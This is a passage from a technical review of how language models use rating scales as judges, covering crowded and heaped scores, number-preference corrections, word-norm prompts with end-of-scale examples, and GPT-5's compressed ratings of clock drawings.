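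Some of the measured error comes from the human reference scores. Licht and colleagues picked 60 pairs of immigration answers that Qwen-2.5-72B and the human scores put in opposite orders. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the study, then judged the pairs without knowing which order came from the model. The majority agreed with the model's order on 41 pairs and with the human order on one, and the rest were ties or unclear.

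### Crowding at the top of the scale

Skewed ratings are a known problem with LLM judges. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) reported them in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* for models that rated news summaries. When models rate other models' answers, the scores often cluster near the top of the scale.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 open models rate two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, one that GPT-4 had preferred and one that it had rejected. The models rated each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 10. The preferred answers often averaged more than 8, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower, between 7 and 8 with some models.

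This alone does not show that the ratings were too high, because both answers in a pair can be good. People also rate such answers above the midpoint, averaging 3.5 and 3.8 out of 5 in two collections of human ratings that the study used. The ties are a clearer sign of a problem. On a 1-to-5 scale, the judges gave both answers the same rating in 43% to 69% of pairs, although GPT-4 preferred one answer in every pair.

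A scale from 1 to 10 reduced the ties to between 23% and 48%, but the extra levels did not always carry information. With InternLM2.5-20B, the share of pairs in the right order rose by 17 percentage points and the share in the wrong order rose by 18, about what random tie-breaking would produce. Llama-3-70B did better, with 11 points more in the right order and 4 more in the wrong one.

Girrbach and colleagues then tried to get finer ratings from signals inside the models, which they call latent ratings. Besides the weighted rating, they used the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether an answer is good. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its next token) just before it gives the rating. The table shows how often each method gave the preferred answer the higher score, averaged over ten benchmarks.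 The researchers broke ties in the direct ratings at random, so that method gets credit for half of its ties.

| Judge | Direct rating, 1 to 10 | Weighted rating | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |

Weighting helped three of the four judges to tell answers apart, but it hardly changed how well their ratings correlated with those that people or GPT-4 had given to single answers (0.60 instead of 0.61 for Llama-3.3-70B, for example). The probability of "yes" correlated less well (0.53 for the same model) because it mostly came out near 0 or 1, whereas the ratings had piled up only near the top of the scale.

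Weighting made the results for Qwen3 14B much worse. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities, and the success of the probes suggests that the model contained usable information about quality. The formula may have contributed. As printed, it multiplies each level by its probability and adds up the results, but it doesn't divide by the total probability of all the levels, as Licht and colleagues do. If a model put a probability of 0.5 on "8" and 0.5 on a word, the formula would give a rating of 4 instead of 8. Whatever the cause, researchers should check how much probability falls on the numbers before relying on weighted ratings.

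### Only 3.5 or 7.5

Crowding can also leave the middle of the scale unused. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had 26 models and three trained examiners grade the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The scale ran from 0 to 10 in half points, so it had 21 levels. Claude Haiku 4.5 used two of them, giving nine answers a 3.5 and six a 7.5.

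Haiku's average score of 5.1 falls within the range of the examiners' averages (4.7, 6.3 and 6.3). But all three examiners gave one answer a 9, and Haiku cannot have given it more than 7.5. Claude 4.6 Opus used six different scores for the same answers, so the prompt did not cause every model to concentrate its scores on a few numbers. Haiku's written justifications were coherent legal analyses, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that its use of the scale had collapsed but its reasoning had not.

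Haiku seems to have chosen a tier from the official grading rules and then given the middle score in that tier's range. The rules define eight tiers, each with its own range of scores, and a grader first chooses a tier and then a score within it. A correct conclusion with "somewhat acceptable" reasoning earns 2 to 5 points, with a midpoint of 3.5, and one with "good" reasoning earns 7 to 8, with a midpoint of 7.5. When Haiku graded a larger set of 150 answers, it also gave a few scores of 1.5 and 5.5, which are the midpoints of two other tiers. If so, the heaps at 3.5 and 7.5 mostly reflect its choice of tiers rather than a preference for particular numbers.

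(The paper illustrates the expected output format with a score of 7.5. If the models saw this illustration, it may have encouraged the 7.5s, but it cannot explain the more common 3.5s.)

### Do models favour certain numbers?

On scales from 0 to 100, models often give multiples of 5 or 10. A common explanation for this heaping is that models produce certain number tokens more often, whatever the item. This could come from their training text. Licht and colleagues point out that "25 percent" appears about five million times in one large collection of training text, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" appear about one million times each.

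The preference could also arise later, in the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* by comparing four small open models before and after that training. The models gave scores from 0 to 9 to translations in seven language pairs and to corrected sentences in three datasets. Before the training, the scores were spread out in varied ways. Afterwards, they clustered around 8, and their distributions were similar even where the human ratings were distributed quite differently.

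Sato and colleagues measured heaping by kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and high when most ratings form one narrow peak. The most extreme case was Gemma's ratings of English–German translations, where kurtosis rose from 0.27 to 128 and the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.33 to 0.08. Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons on corrected sentences but in only 15 of 28 on translations.

The measure also misses some heaps, because two separate peaks lower kurtosis instead of raising it. For example, Haiku's fifteen bar-exam scores are about as heaped as ratings can be, but their kurtosis is about −1.8.

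Although the trained models' scores heaped on a few numbers, their correlation with human ratings of translations was higher than before training in 24 of 28 comparisons. The four exceptions all involved Gemma, in the language pairs where its scores had the highest kurtosis. Sato and colleagues note that scores may have been widely spread before training just because the models did not follow the instructions and gave more or less random numbers.

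Sato and colleagues' results also indicate that a model's preference for 8 depends on what it is rating. The trained models' scores did not cluster heavily on particular numbers for translations from Nepali and Sinhala into English, although the scale and prompt wording were the same as for German. They suggest this may be because the training data contained little text in these languages.

### Correcting ratings with random numbers

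If a model has a preference for certain numbers, it should show up when there is nothing to rate. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured it by asking models for random numbers and then corrected their ratings accordingly:

1. ChatGPT writes 100 versions of a request for a random whole number within the range of the scale, and the researchers keep the ten that the judge model finds most predictable as text.
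2. The judge model's probabilities for each number, averaged over the ten requests, give P_random(y), its preference for the number y.
3. The correction for each number is B(y) = log U(y) − log P_random(y), where U(y) is the probability that y would have if all levels were equally likely.
4. When the model rates an item, the researchers add λ × B(y) to its raw score for each number, from which the probabilities are computed. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction.

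At a temperature of 1, this is the same as multiplying each probability by (U(y) / P_random(y))^λ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose that a model prompted for a random number from 1 to 5 outputs 4 with probability 0.4 and each other number with probability 0.15. With λ = 1, the correction halves the probability of a 4 and multiplies the others by 1.33 before rescaling. An item with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 on levels 3, 4 and 5 then has probabilities of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. Its most likely rating drops from 4 to 3, and its weighted rating falls from 3.8 to 3.68.

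In a second version of the method, the instructions for the rating task come before the request for a random number. Asato and colleagues tested both versions on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the weighted ratings and human ratings.

| Task | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, with task instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of answers (0 to 4) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
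| Coherence of summaries (1 to 5) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Similarity of sentences (0 to 5) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Relatedness of sentences (0 to 5) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The largest gain was on sentence similarity and came mainly from Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four models rose from 0.75 to 0.78 on average. The correction reduced errors more than it improved rankings. On summaries, for example, the mean squared error fell from 2.15 to 1.02.

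An older method, contextual calibration, measures the preference by replacing the item with a meaningless text such as "N/A". It did slightly better than random numbers on helpfulness and relatedness, and worse on the other two tasks, so random numbers are a reasonable way to measure the preference but not clearly the best.

The method also needs human ratings, because the researchers chose λ separately for each model and task using between 208 and 1,500 rated items. The chosen λ did not always work as well on new items. When they allowed values up to 10 instead of 1, the average correlation for summaries fell from 0.38 to 0.31 in the version with task instructions.

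The gains are evidence that a bias toward certain numbers distorts some ratings. This bias also differed between models. When asked for random numbers, Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest ones, Gemma favoured both ends of the range, and Qwen and Mistral often gave 1. These differences could help explain why different models' scores for the same texts pile up on different numbers.

The helpfulness ratings do not fit this explanation. People gave the top level, 4, more often than any other, but four of the five models gave most answers a 3. When asked for random numbers, the models rarely chose 3, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. Asato and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability. The level labels may also have mattered. The prompt defined a 4 as an answer that "perfectly and comprehensively" addressed the request, and a 3 as one that "could be slightly more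 comprehensive", which is true of almost any answer. Nobody tested the same task with other labels.

A preference for certain numbers that holds for every item also cannot explain why Llama-3.3-70B gave the campaign ads mostly 1s and 8s but gave the immigration answers many 6s. Some of that difference may come from the texts themselves, since many campaign ads either praise or attack a candidate. Even the preference when picking random numbers changed with the range of the scale, and it changed considerably when the task instructions came first, before the model had seen anything to rate.

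## Word ratings: showing examples of the lowest and highest level

Psycholinguistic experiments on how people understand and produce language often depend on properties of words that can't be counted, such as how concrete or familiar a word is. To measure these properties, researchers ask people to rate thousands of words and average the ratings of each word. The resulting tables are called word norms. Language models can extend these norms to words that nobody has rated. Many of the prompts used for this contain example ratings, but only for the two ends of the scale.

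### The concreteness prompt

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide for researchers, recommends a prompt that asks how concrete a word is, from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). The prompt lists "essentialness", "although" and "hope" as words that would get a 1, and "bat", "frangipane" and "blackbird" as words that would get a 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 have neither examples nor labels. The researcher sends the whole prompt again for each word, so the model can compare that word only with the six examples.

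Conde and colleagues argue that without examples, the model has to set the extremes of the scale itself. It may then use too narrow a range, with ratings only between 2 and 4. The drawback of examples is that the researcher influences the output, whereas a zero-shot prompt relies on what the model learned in training.

This is practical advice based on experience. The guide warns that ratings could be squeezed between 2 and 4, but this is not a measured result. Conde and colleagues advise researchers to try different prompts and compare the output with human ratings.

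The right meanings for the lowest and highest levels also depend on the words in the study. On a familiarity scale from 1 to 7, a 1 could mean "I have never seen this word" or "I may have seen it but don't know what it means". If the list contains only fairly common words, the first meaning leaves level 1 almost unused. Example words can show the model which meaning the researcher intends.

### Do the examples help?

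The prompt comes from *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, in which Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rate 62,889 expressions such as "shoot a film". The weighted ratings correlated at 0.81 with human ratings. The human ratings had a reliability of 0.84, so the highest possible correlation was the square root of that, about 0.92.

Martínez and colleagues write that the example words "slightly improve" the correlation, but they don't give the correlation without the examples. They also report that the few prompt changes they tried moved the correlations by less than 0.04. If removing the examples was one of those changes, the examples improved the correlation by less than 0.04. Conde and colleagues later gave 0.05 as an illustration of a gain large enough to justify adding examples.

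But correlation is a poor test of this benefit, because it stays the same when a model's ratings all move closer to the middle by the same proportion. Testing the advice would require counts of how often the model uses each level with and without the examples, and neither study reports them.

Other studies have used the same design. *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* (Conde, Martínez et al., 2026) used three low and three high example words on a scale from 1 to 7. *AI-generated estimates of familiarity, concreteness, valence and arousal* (Martínez, Conde et al., 2024) gave GPT-4o three examples at each end of the scale for three of the four properties of Spanish words, but none for familiarity. The familiarity ratings still correlated with human ratings at about 0.8, so a prompt without examples can work well. No property was rated both with and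 without examples, so the study doesn't show what examples would have added.

The Spanish study also tested longer instructions for concreteness, but they did not improve the correlations. Some large disagreements remained. For example, the average human rating for "poesía" (poetry) was below 3 out of 7, while GPT-4o's was above 5.5. Defining the ends of the scale more clearly would probably not resolve this disagreement, which seems to be about whether a poem is a physical thing.

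English familiarity ratings also suggest that a model's ratings can correlate well with human ratings without examples in the prompt. *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print* (Green, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that asked GPT-4o to rate the familiarity of more than 400,000 words and expressions. The prompt defined familiarity but gave no examples. The correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.66 to 0.87, similar to those between different sets of human ratings.

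Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, found weaker correlations when using zero-shot prompts. Ten open models rated over 100,000 words on 14 properties, and the models' average correlations with human norms ranged from 0.48 to 0.67. The missing examples may not be the reason, since the study also used different models and included properties that are hard to rate, such as how strongly a word relates to smell or taste.

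Their analysis also shows how a narrow range can be mistaken for something else. Kriegmair and Wulff split each rating into five parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The "word" part is the rating the models agree on, and the "model" part is a constant amount by which one model rates every word higher or lower. The "model × word" part is how far a model's rating of a particular word differs from what those two parts predict. It accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, and the researchers interpret it as individuality rather than response bias. But a model that uses too narrow a range of the scale rates abstract words too high and concrete words too low. A constant can't account for errors in opposite directions, so these errors are counted as individuality too. Some of the 16.9% may therefore reflect how widely each model spreads its ratings.

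### What happens between the ends

A model can still use the levels in between when the prompt shows examples of only the lowest and highest. For "shoot a film", GPT-4o assigned a probability of 0.65 to a 4 and 0.35 to a 3, although the prompt contained no example of either rating. The expression "high air pressure" got a weighted rating of 3.12.

The ratings of valence, which is how positive or negative a word feels, are better evidence. The scale ran from 1 to 9, and the prompt again gave three examples at each end. To check GPT-4o's ratings against new human ones, Martínez and colleagues sorted the expressions into eight groups by weighted rating, from below 2 to above 8, and drew 12 from each. GPT-4o's ratings must therefore have covered the whole scale, even though the prompt gave examples of only two of its nine levels.

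The examples don't show where each middle level begins. Two raters could agree on all six example words and still disagree on whether "shoot a film" deserves a 3 or a 4. The model has to set these boundaries itself, and giving examples of only the lowest and highest levels might also distort them.

Examples of the lowest and highest levels might draw ratings toward the ends of the scale, because a model may give each item the same rating as the example it most resembles. On concreteness, GPT-4o did give more extreme ratings than the human averages. Its weighted ratings also clustered near whole numbers, which happens when a model puts most of its probability on a single level.

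There are also hints that GPT-4o copied from the examples when it rated arousal, which is how exciting or calming a word feels. The prompt listed "grain" as a 1 and "lover" as a 9. The ten expressions with the lowest ratings included "rye seed", "oat grass" and "oat bran". "Latin lover" and "love affair" were among the 18 expressions that GPT-4o rated above 8.8 for arousal but near the middle for valence. The valence prompt listed "vacation" as a 9, and "summer vacation" and "vacation time" were both in the top ten for valence.

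The model could easily have produced these results without copying. People also rate "grain" as one of the least exciting words and "vacation" as one of the most pleasant, which is presumably why the researchers chose them. Repeating the ratings with different example words would show how much the choice of examples affects the results.

Human averages are also a misleading standard for extreme ratings. If 20 of 25 people give a word a 5 and the other five give it a 4, the average is 4.8, although most people used the top level. A model that is nearly certain of a 5 gets a weighted rating close to 5. Martínez and colleagues think averaging probably explains why people's ratings looked less extreme. Comparing GPT-4o's ratings with those of individual people would show whether it overused the ends of the scale.

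The examples added to this difference because the prompt listed words such as "vacation" as a 9 for valence, while people's average rating was about 8.5. A model that followed the examples exactly would give more extreme ratings than the human averages used to check it.

The new human ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's order. Sixteen people rated 96 expressions for valence and 23 people rated another 96 for arousal, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.95 and 0.92. These correlations are higher than a random sample would give, because the researchers chose expressions from across GPT-4o's whole range. The agreement still helps to rule out that GPT-4o was just repeating published norms from its training data, since nobody had published valence or arousal ratings for these expressions. But GPT-4o's ratings were more extreme than the human averages, few of which were below 2 or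 above 6 on the 7-point scale that people used.

Examples at the ends could also have the opposite effect and draw ratings toward the middle. Under Parducci's range-frequency theory, a rating depends on both an item's position in the range of items the rater has seen and its rank among them. Suppose an expression is a quarter of the way from the most abstract example to the most concrete, with three examples more abstract than it and three more concrete. Its position in the range is 0.25, but its position in the rank order is 0.5. Weighting the two equally gives 0.375, or a rating of 2.5 instead of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

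GPT-4o's valence ratings of the expressions clustered around the middle of the scale. This is weak evidence that the examples moved ratings toward the middle, because many everyday expressions are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Without ratings of the same expressions from a prompt with no examples, we can't tell whether the examples moved ratings toward the middle, toward the ends or not at all.

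### The familiarity test

Conde and colleagues compared prompts with and without examples in a test of word familiarity. GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B rated 2,545 English words from 1 to 7. The prompt with examples gave "imam" as a 2, "theology" as a 4 and "fridge" as a 7. According to the guide, examples should cover all possible values, but these three omit four of the seven levels, including the lowest.

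The study compared the models' ratings with two sets of human ratings, Glasgow and MRC, whose Spearman correlation with each other was 0.80. GPT-4o-mini's best correlations were about the same, 0.82 with Glasgow and 0.79 with MRC, and the few-shot prompt did best over the two sets together. Llama's best prompt defined familiarity and labelled the ends and midpoint of the scale but gave no examples.

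Other details of the method had large effects:

- Using weighted ratings instead of the model's single answer raised the correlation by up to 0.10 for GPT-4o-mini and by about 0.30 for Llama.
- Removing the colon and quotation marks that set off the word in the prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's correlation by 0.12.

A fair test of examples therefore has to keep the rest of the prompt the same, down to the punctuation.

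The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the human ratings of 1,500 of the words and tested it on the other 1,045. The correlation rose to about 0.9. The table shows the gain with each set of training ratings.

| Training ratings | Gain on Glasgow | Gain on MRC |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| MRC | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Average of the two | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The gain on each set shrank by more than half when the training ratings came from the other set. The model seems to have learned partly how familiar the words are and partly the quirks of one group of raters.

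After training on the average of the two human sets, GPT-4o-mini agreed with each set better than the sets agreed with each other. This is partly to be expected, because an average lies between the sets it combines. If two equally spread sets correlate at 0.80, their average correlates with each of them at about 0.95. These results are all correlations, so they don't show whether GPT-4o-mini used 1s and 7s as often as people did, before or after fine-tuning.

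### Whole numbers after training on decimals

Fine-tuning shows a model far more ratings than a prompt usually does, but the model may still not use all the values it has seen. Green and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 human ratings that included decimals, to estimate the age at which people learn English words. According to Conde and colleagues, GPT-4o still tended to answer in whole numbers, even though the instructions allowed decimals.

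They suggest that tokens may play a part. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token, while a number such as 4.25 takes several. To write 4.25, the model must follow the "4" with a decimal point instead of stopping. This explanation is plausible, but training on decimals should have made the model more likely to continue, and nobody has tested how much the number of tokens matters.

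Conde and colleagues also noticed more generally that answers from models fine-tuned on decimals seemed to take fewer different values than the original model's weighted ratings. This could be partly because the method changed. Weighted ratings can take many values between the levels, but they are much harder to compute when answers can have decimals and therefore several tokens, so researchers usually take the model's single answer instead.

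The range of the training ratings also affects a model's estimates. In a Spanish study that Conde and colleagues describe, the human raters put every word learned after age 11 into one category, "11+". The model fine-tuned on these ratings estimated an age of 10 or 11 for all words that people learn late.

GPT-4o could fill in the levels between the examples for 1 and 5, but the Spanish model did not go beyond the highest rating in its training data. Three examples in a prompt influence a model much less than thousands of training ratings do, but a researcher whose lowest example is a 2, as in the familiarity prompt, should still check whether the model gives any 1s.

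## Clock drawings: showing examples of every level

When a prompt gives example words only for the two ends of a scale, the model has to work out the levels in between. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) instead showed examples of every level, using drawings of clocks, but GPT-5 still gave too few of the lowest and highest ratings. They conclude that this tendency is intrinsic to current models, but their numbers also fit more ordinary explanations.

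### The drawings and the raters

In the clock-drawing test, a person draws a clock with its hands at ten past eleven. The test takes less than two minutes and helps doctors screen for dementia. Zhang and colleagues used drawings from the National Health and Aging Trends Study (NHATS), a yearly survey of Americans aged 65 and over. The scoring scale has six levels, from 0 ("not recognizable as a clock") to 5 (an accurate drawing). Levels 1, 2 and 3 mean severe, moderate and mild distortion, and 4 means a "reasonably accurate" drawing.

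The survey's coders were mostly lay people. They had two hours of training and then scored 219 practice clocks that two neuropsychology fellows had also scored, according to *Using Deep Learning Neural Networks to Improve Dementia Detection* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2024). The survey kept the coders whose scores agreed well enough with the fellows' scores.

Zhang and colleagues set aside a fifth of their 63,351 drawings for testing and picked 100 from each level except level 0, where they took all 97. The 597 drawings are therefore split almost evenly across levels, whereas fewer than 1% of the drawings set aside were at level 0.

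Four models rated each drawing from a prompt with the six level labels but no examples. For comparison, the researchers trained several vision models on the roughly 50,000 other NHATS drawings. The best was ViT-Ordinal, a vision transformer (a neural network that processes an image as small patches). The last two columns of the table use the researchers' cutoff for possible impairment, a score of 3 or lower.

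| Rater | Mean absolute error | Within one level | Impaired drawings detected | Unimpaired drawings cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ordinal (trained) | 0.52 | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 99% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 96% | 31% |

### Too few 0s and 5s

GPT-5 came within one level of the coders' ratings as often as the trained model did, but it was often wrong at the ends of the scale. Of the 97 drawings at level 0, it rated 57 as level 1 and only 34 as level 0. Of the 100 drawings at level 5, it rated 60 as level 4 and only 22 as level 5. Gemini rated just 3 of those 100 as level 5.

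Most of GPT-5's errors at the ends of the scale don't change the screening result. A drawing scored 1 instead of 0 still counts as impaired, and one scored 4 instead of 5 still counts as unimpaired. Scoring a 0 as a 1 would not matter under a stricter cutoff either, such as the 0 or 1 that *Automated Evaluation of Conventional Clock-Drawing Test Using Deep Neural Network* gives for NHATS. Scoring a 5 as a 4 would matter to a clinic that looks for mild disorders and follows up on every 4.

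The other three models were too harsh on good drawings, which was a bigger problem than compression. They gave a 3 or lower to more than half of the drawings at levels 4 and 5.

Zhang and colleagues point out that GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings at level 4, more than the 22 at level 5. They take this as a sign that GPT-5 can see what deserves a top rating but holds back when a drawing really deserves one. The full set of ratings for the two levels suggests something else. (The figures for level 4 follow from the 81% in the table above, so two of them are approximate.)

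| Coders' rating | GPT-5: 3 or lower | GPT-5: 4 | GPT-5: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 20 | about 54 | 26 |
| 5 | 18 | 60 | 22 |

GPT-5 rated the level 4 and level 5 drawings almost identically. If it had distinguished the best drawings but rarely given 5s, it should still have given more 5s to the level 5 drawings than to the level 4 drawings. It seems that GPT-5 either could not distinguish the two groups or rated them on different features than the coders did.

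At the low end, by contrast, GPT-5 gave a 0 to only 34 of the drawings that the coders rated 0, and to 2 of those they rated 1. It could therefore tell many of them apart, but it required a worse drawing than the coders did before it gave a 0. This fits an aversion to extreme ratings, but also a literal reading of "not recognizable as a clock", especially since the prompt had already called the image a clock drawing.

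### Errors at the ends can only point inward

A wrong rating can only be too low for a level 5 drawing and too high for a level 0 drawing, so errors toward the middle on these drawings do not prove that a rater prefers the middle of the scale.

Suppose a rater with no such preference gets half the drawings right at every level and otherwise picks a neighbouring level at random. Levels 0 and 5 have only one neighbour, so every error there moves the rating toward the middle of the scale. The average rating is 0.5 for drawings at level 0 and 4.5 for drawings at level 5, and the slope of the ratings on the true levels is 0.86 instead of 1. Random errors and the limits of the scale alone can therefore produce what looks like central compression.

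Zhang and colleagues' argument therefore depends on the comparison with ViT-Ordinal, which rated the same drawings under the same limits. GPT-5 made inward errors on 203 drawings (34.0%), and ViT-Ordinal made them on 153 (25.6%). GPT-5's slope was also lower by 0.049 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096).

The difference in slope is small. It narrows the range of average ratings by about a quarter of a level between level 0 and level 5. The researchers report p-values of 0.020 for the slope and below 0.001 for the inward errors, which match one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would give about 0.04 and 0.002.

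A more serious weakness in the comparison of inward errors is that the percentages are shares of all ratings rather than of errors. GPT-5 made more errors of every kind. Its average errors imply that it gave the wrong level to roughly 57% of the drawings, against roughly 42% for ViT-Ordinal. By these estimates, about six in ten of each rater's errors pointed inward. The test shows that GPT-5 was less accurate, but it doesn't show that its errors were more likely to point inward.

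GPT-5 did worse at the ends of the scale than in the middle, which is better evidence of compression. It was wrong about 141 of the 197 drawings at levels 0 and 5, or 72%, but about half of those at levels 1 to 4. Random misjudgments should produce the opposite pattern, because a rater who slightly overestimates a drawing at level 4 may give it a 5, while one who overestimates a drawing at level 5 still gives it a 5.

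So GPT-5 did underuse the ends of the scale, but ViT-Ordinal isn't a neutral standard. It learned in training where the NHATS coders draw the line between a 4 and a 5, while GPT-5 had to guess this from the words "reasonably accurate" and "accurate". Some of the reference ratings may also have come from a similar model. Hu and colleagues report that NHATS has scored its drawings since 2022 with a vision transformer they developed, and Zhang and colleagues' data include drawings from 2022 onward.

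### Why an uncertain rater moves inward

A rater who wants to be as close as possible to the right answer should avoid the ends of the scale when in doubt. Suppose the rater thinks a drawing is a 5 with probability 0.4, a 4 with probability 0.3 and a 3 with probability 0.3. If the rater answers 5, the expected absolute error is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.9. The table compares the three possible answers.

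| Answer | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error | Chance of being exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 40% |

Level 5 is the most likely, but 4 has the smallest expected error. In the middle of the scale, the same amount of doubt may not change the best answer. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on levels 2, 3 and 4, the best answer is 3 by all three measures, because levels 2 and 4 are equally likely. At the top of the scale, there is no level 6 to balance the probabilities on 3 and 4.

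The best answer depends on how the researcher measures error. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* that it is the most likely level if only exact matches count, the median of the model's probability distribution over the levels for absolute error, and the mean of that distribution for squared error. In their example, a model gives a product review a 0.3 probability of one star, 0.3 of three stars and 0.4 of five. The most likely rating is five stars, but the median is three.

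They tested this with Google's PaLM-2 models on Amazon reviews. Taking the median of 16 sampled ratings instead of the model's usual answer reduced the mean absolute error from 0.495 to 0.474 for the smallest model, but only from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest. The benefit generally shrank as the models grew, in some cases because larger models were more certain of their ratings.

ViT-Ordinal follows the median rule by design. For each level from 1 to 5, it estimates the probability that the drawing deserves at least that level, and its rating is the number of levels for which this probability is at least 0.5. With the probabilities in the table, its rating would be 4. So its ratings also move away from the ends of the scale when it is uncertain, and this may have happened less often than with GPT-5 simply because ViT-Ordinal was uncertain less often.

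GPT-5's case is less clear because it rated the drawings at a temperature of 0, which normally produces the most likely answer, and in the example that is 5. Uncertainty can explain GPT-5's 4s only if it made "4" the most likely token. A model could learn this pattern from training text in which people rate cautiously when unsure.

There is some evidence that models do make such allowances when they look at images. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine models to estimate quantities such as the ratio of two line lengths. Llama-4 Maverick's estimates of this ratio drifted toward the centre of the range, as people's estimates do. The researchers describe such behaviour with the formula

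estimate = w × what the model sees + (1 − w) × the average it expects

The weight w should fall when the image is less reliable. For example, if the true ratio is 0.9, the expected average is 0.5 and w is 0.8, the estimate is 0.82. If blurring the image lowers w to 0.6, the estimate drops to 0.74. The more accurate models in the study generally did shift toward the expected average when the researchers blurred the images or gave the models a longer history of earlier trials. (In people, too, Xiang, Graeber and colleagues, in *Confidence and central tendency in perceptual judgment*, connect the pull toward the centre with confidence.)

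The same experiment would work with clock drawings. If GPT-5's ratings move inward because of uncertainty, blurring the drawings should produce more 1s at level 0 and more 4s at level 5. If GPT-5 avoids the numbers 0 and 5 themselves, blurring should make little difference.

### Thirty examples

Zhang and colleagues considered whether GPT-5 avoided the ends of the scale because it had never seen what a 0 or a 5 looks like. To test this, they placed 30 rated example drawings, five for each level, before each new drawing. The table also includes results from their second experiment, in which they removed the clinical language from the prompt.

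| Prompt for GPT-5 | Mean absolute error | Within one level | Correct at level 0 | Correct at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.67 | 92% | 35% | 22% |
| 30 examples | 0.56 | 94% | 41% | 52% |
| No examples, no clinical language | 0.82 | 87% | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped a lot at the top of the scale but hardly at all at the bottom. The rise from 35% to 41% at level 0 is six more drawings out of 97, which could be chance. The researchers conclude that examples weaken the central tendency but do not remove it, and they report the same pattern for Gemini and Claude.

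With 30 examples, however, GPT-5 was about as accurate as ViT-Ordinal, a model trained on about 50,000 drawings. GPT-5's mean absolute error was 0.56 against ViT-Ordinal's 0.52, and it came within one level slightly more often (94% against 91%). The comparison of inward errors used GPT-5's ratings without examples. The examples cut its errors at the two ends of the scale from 141 to 105. If its inward errors at the other levels stayed the same, 28.0% of its ratings with examples were inward errors, not significantly more than ViT-Ordinal's 25.6%.

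The examples also helped in the middle of the scale. With them, GPT-5 correctly rated 36 drawings at the ends of the scale that it had previously got wrong. If each had been off by one level, these corrections would account for about 0.06 of the 0.11 drop in the mean error. The rest would have come from better ratings elsewhere or from smaller errors.

It isn't clear what GPT-5 learned from the examples. They show what a drawing at each level looks like, but having the same number for every level also suggests that the levels are equally common. The levels were equally common in the test set, so GPT-5 could have improved by learning the frequencies alone.

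Suppose a set of features is twice as common in level-5 drawings as in level-4 drawings. If a rater believes level 4 is three times as common as level 5 overall, the odds for a drawing with those features are 3 to 2 in favour of a 4. If the rater believes the levels are equally common, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of a 5. The rating changes even though the rater has learned nothing new about what a 5 looks like.

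Models respond to such information. Ma and colleagues found that telling models the range of earlier values strongly affected their estimates, and that a misleading range increased the errors. Outside the balanced test set, equal numbers of examples at each level would also be misleading, because they suggest that one drawing in six is at level 0, about 20 times the actual share in NHATS.

Learning the frequencies alone would probably have helped at both ends of the scale, but level 0 barely improved. This suggests that GPT-5 also learned something specific about level 5, possibly which time the clock should show. The standard prompt described a 5 as an "accurate depiction of the clock task" but didn't specify the time. GPT-5 may have learned in training that ten past eleven is usual, but the examples showed it directly.

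Three experiments would separate the effects. The first would tell GPT-5 that the six levels are equally common but show it no example drawings. The second would keep the 30 examples and test GPT-5 on a set of drawings in which the levels occur in their natural proportions. The third would use different numbers of examples for different levels, as some studies of essay grading do.

### Removing the clinical language

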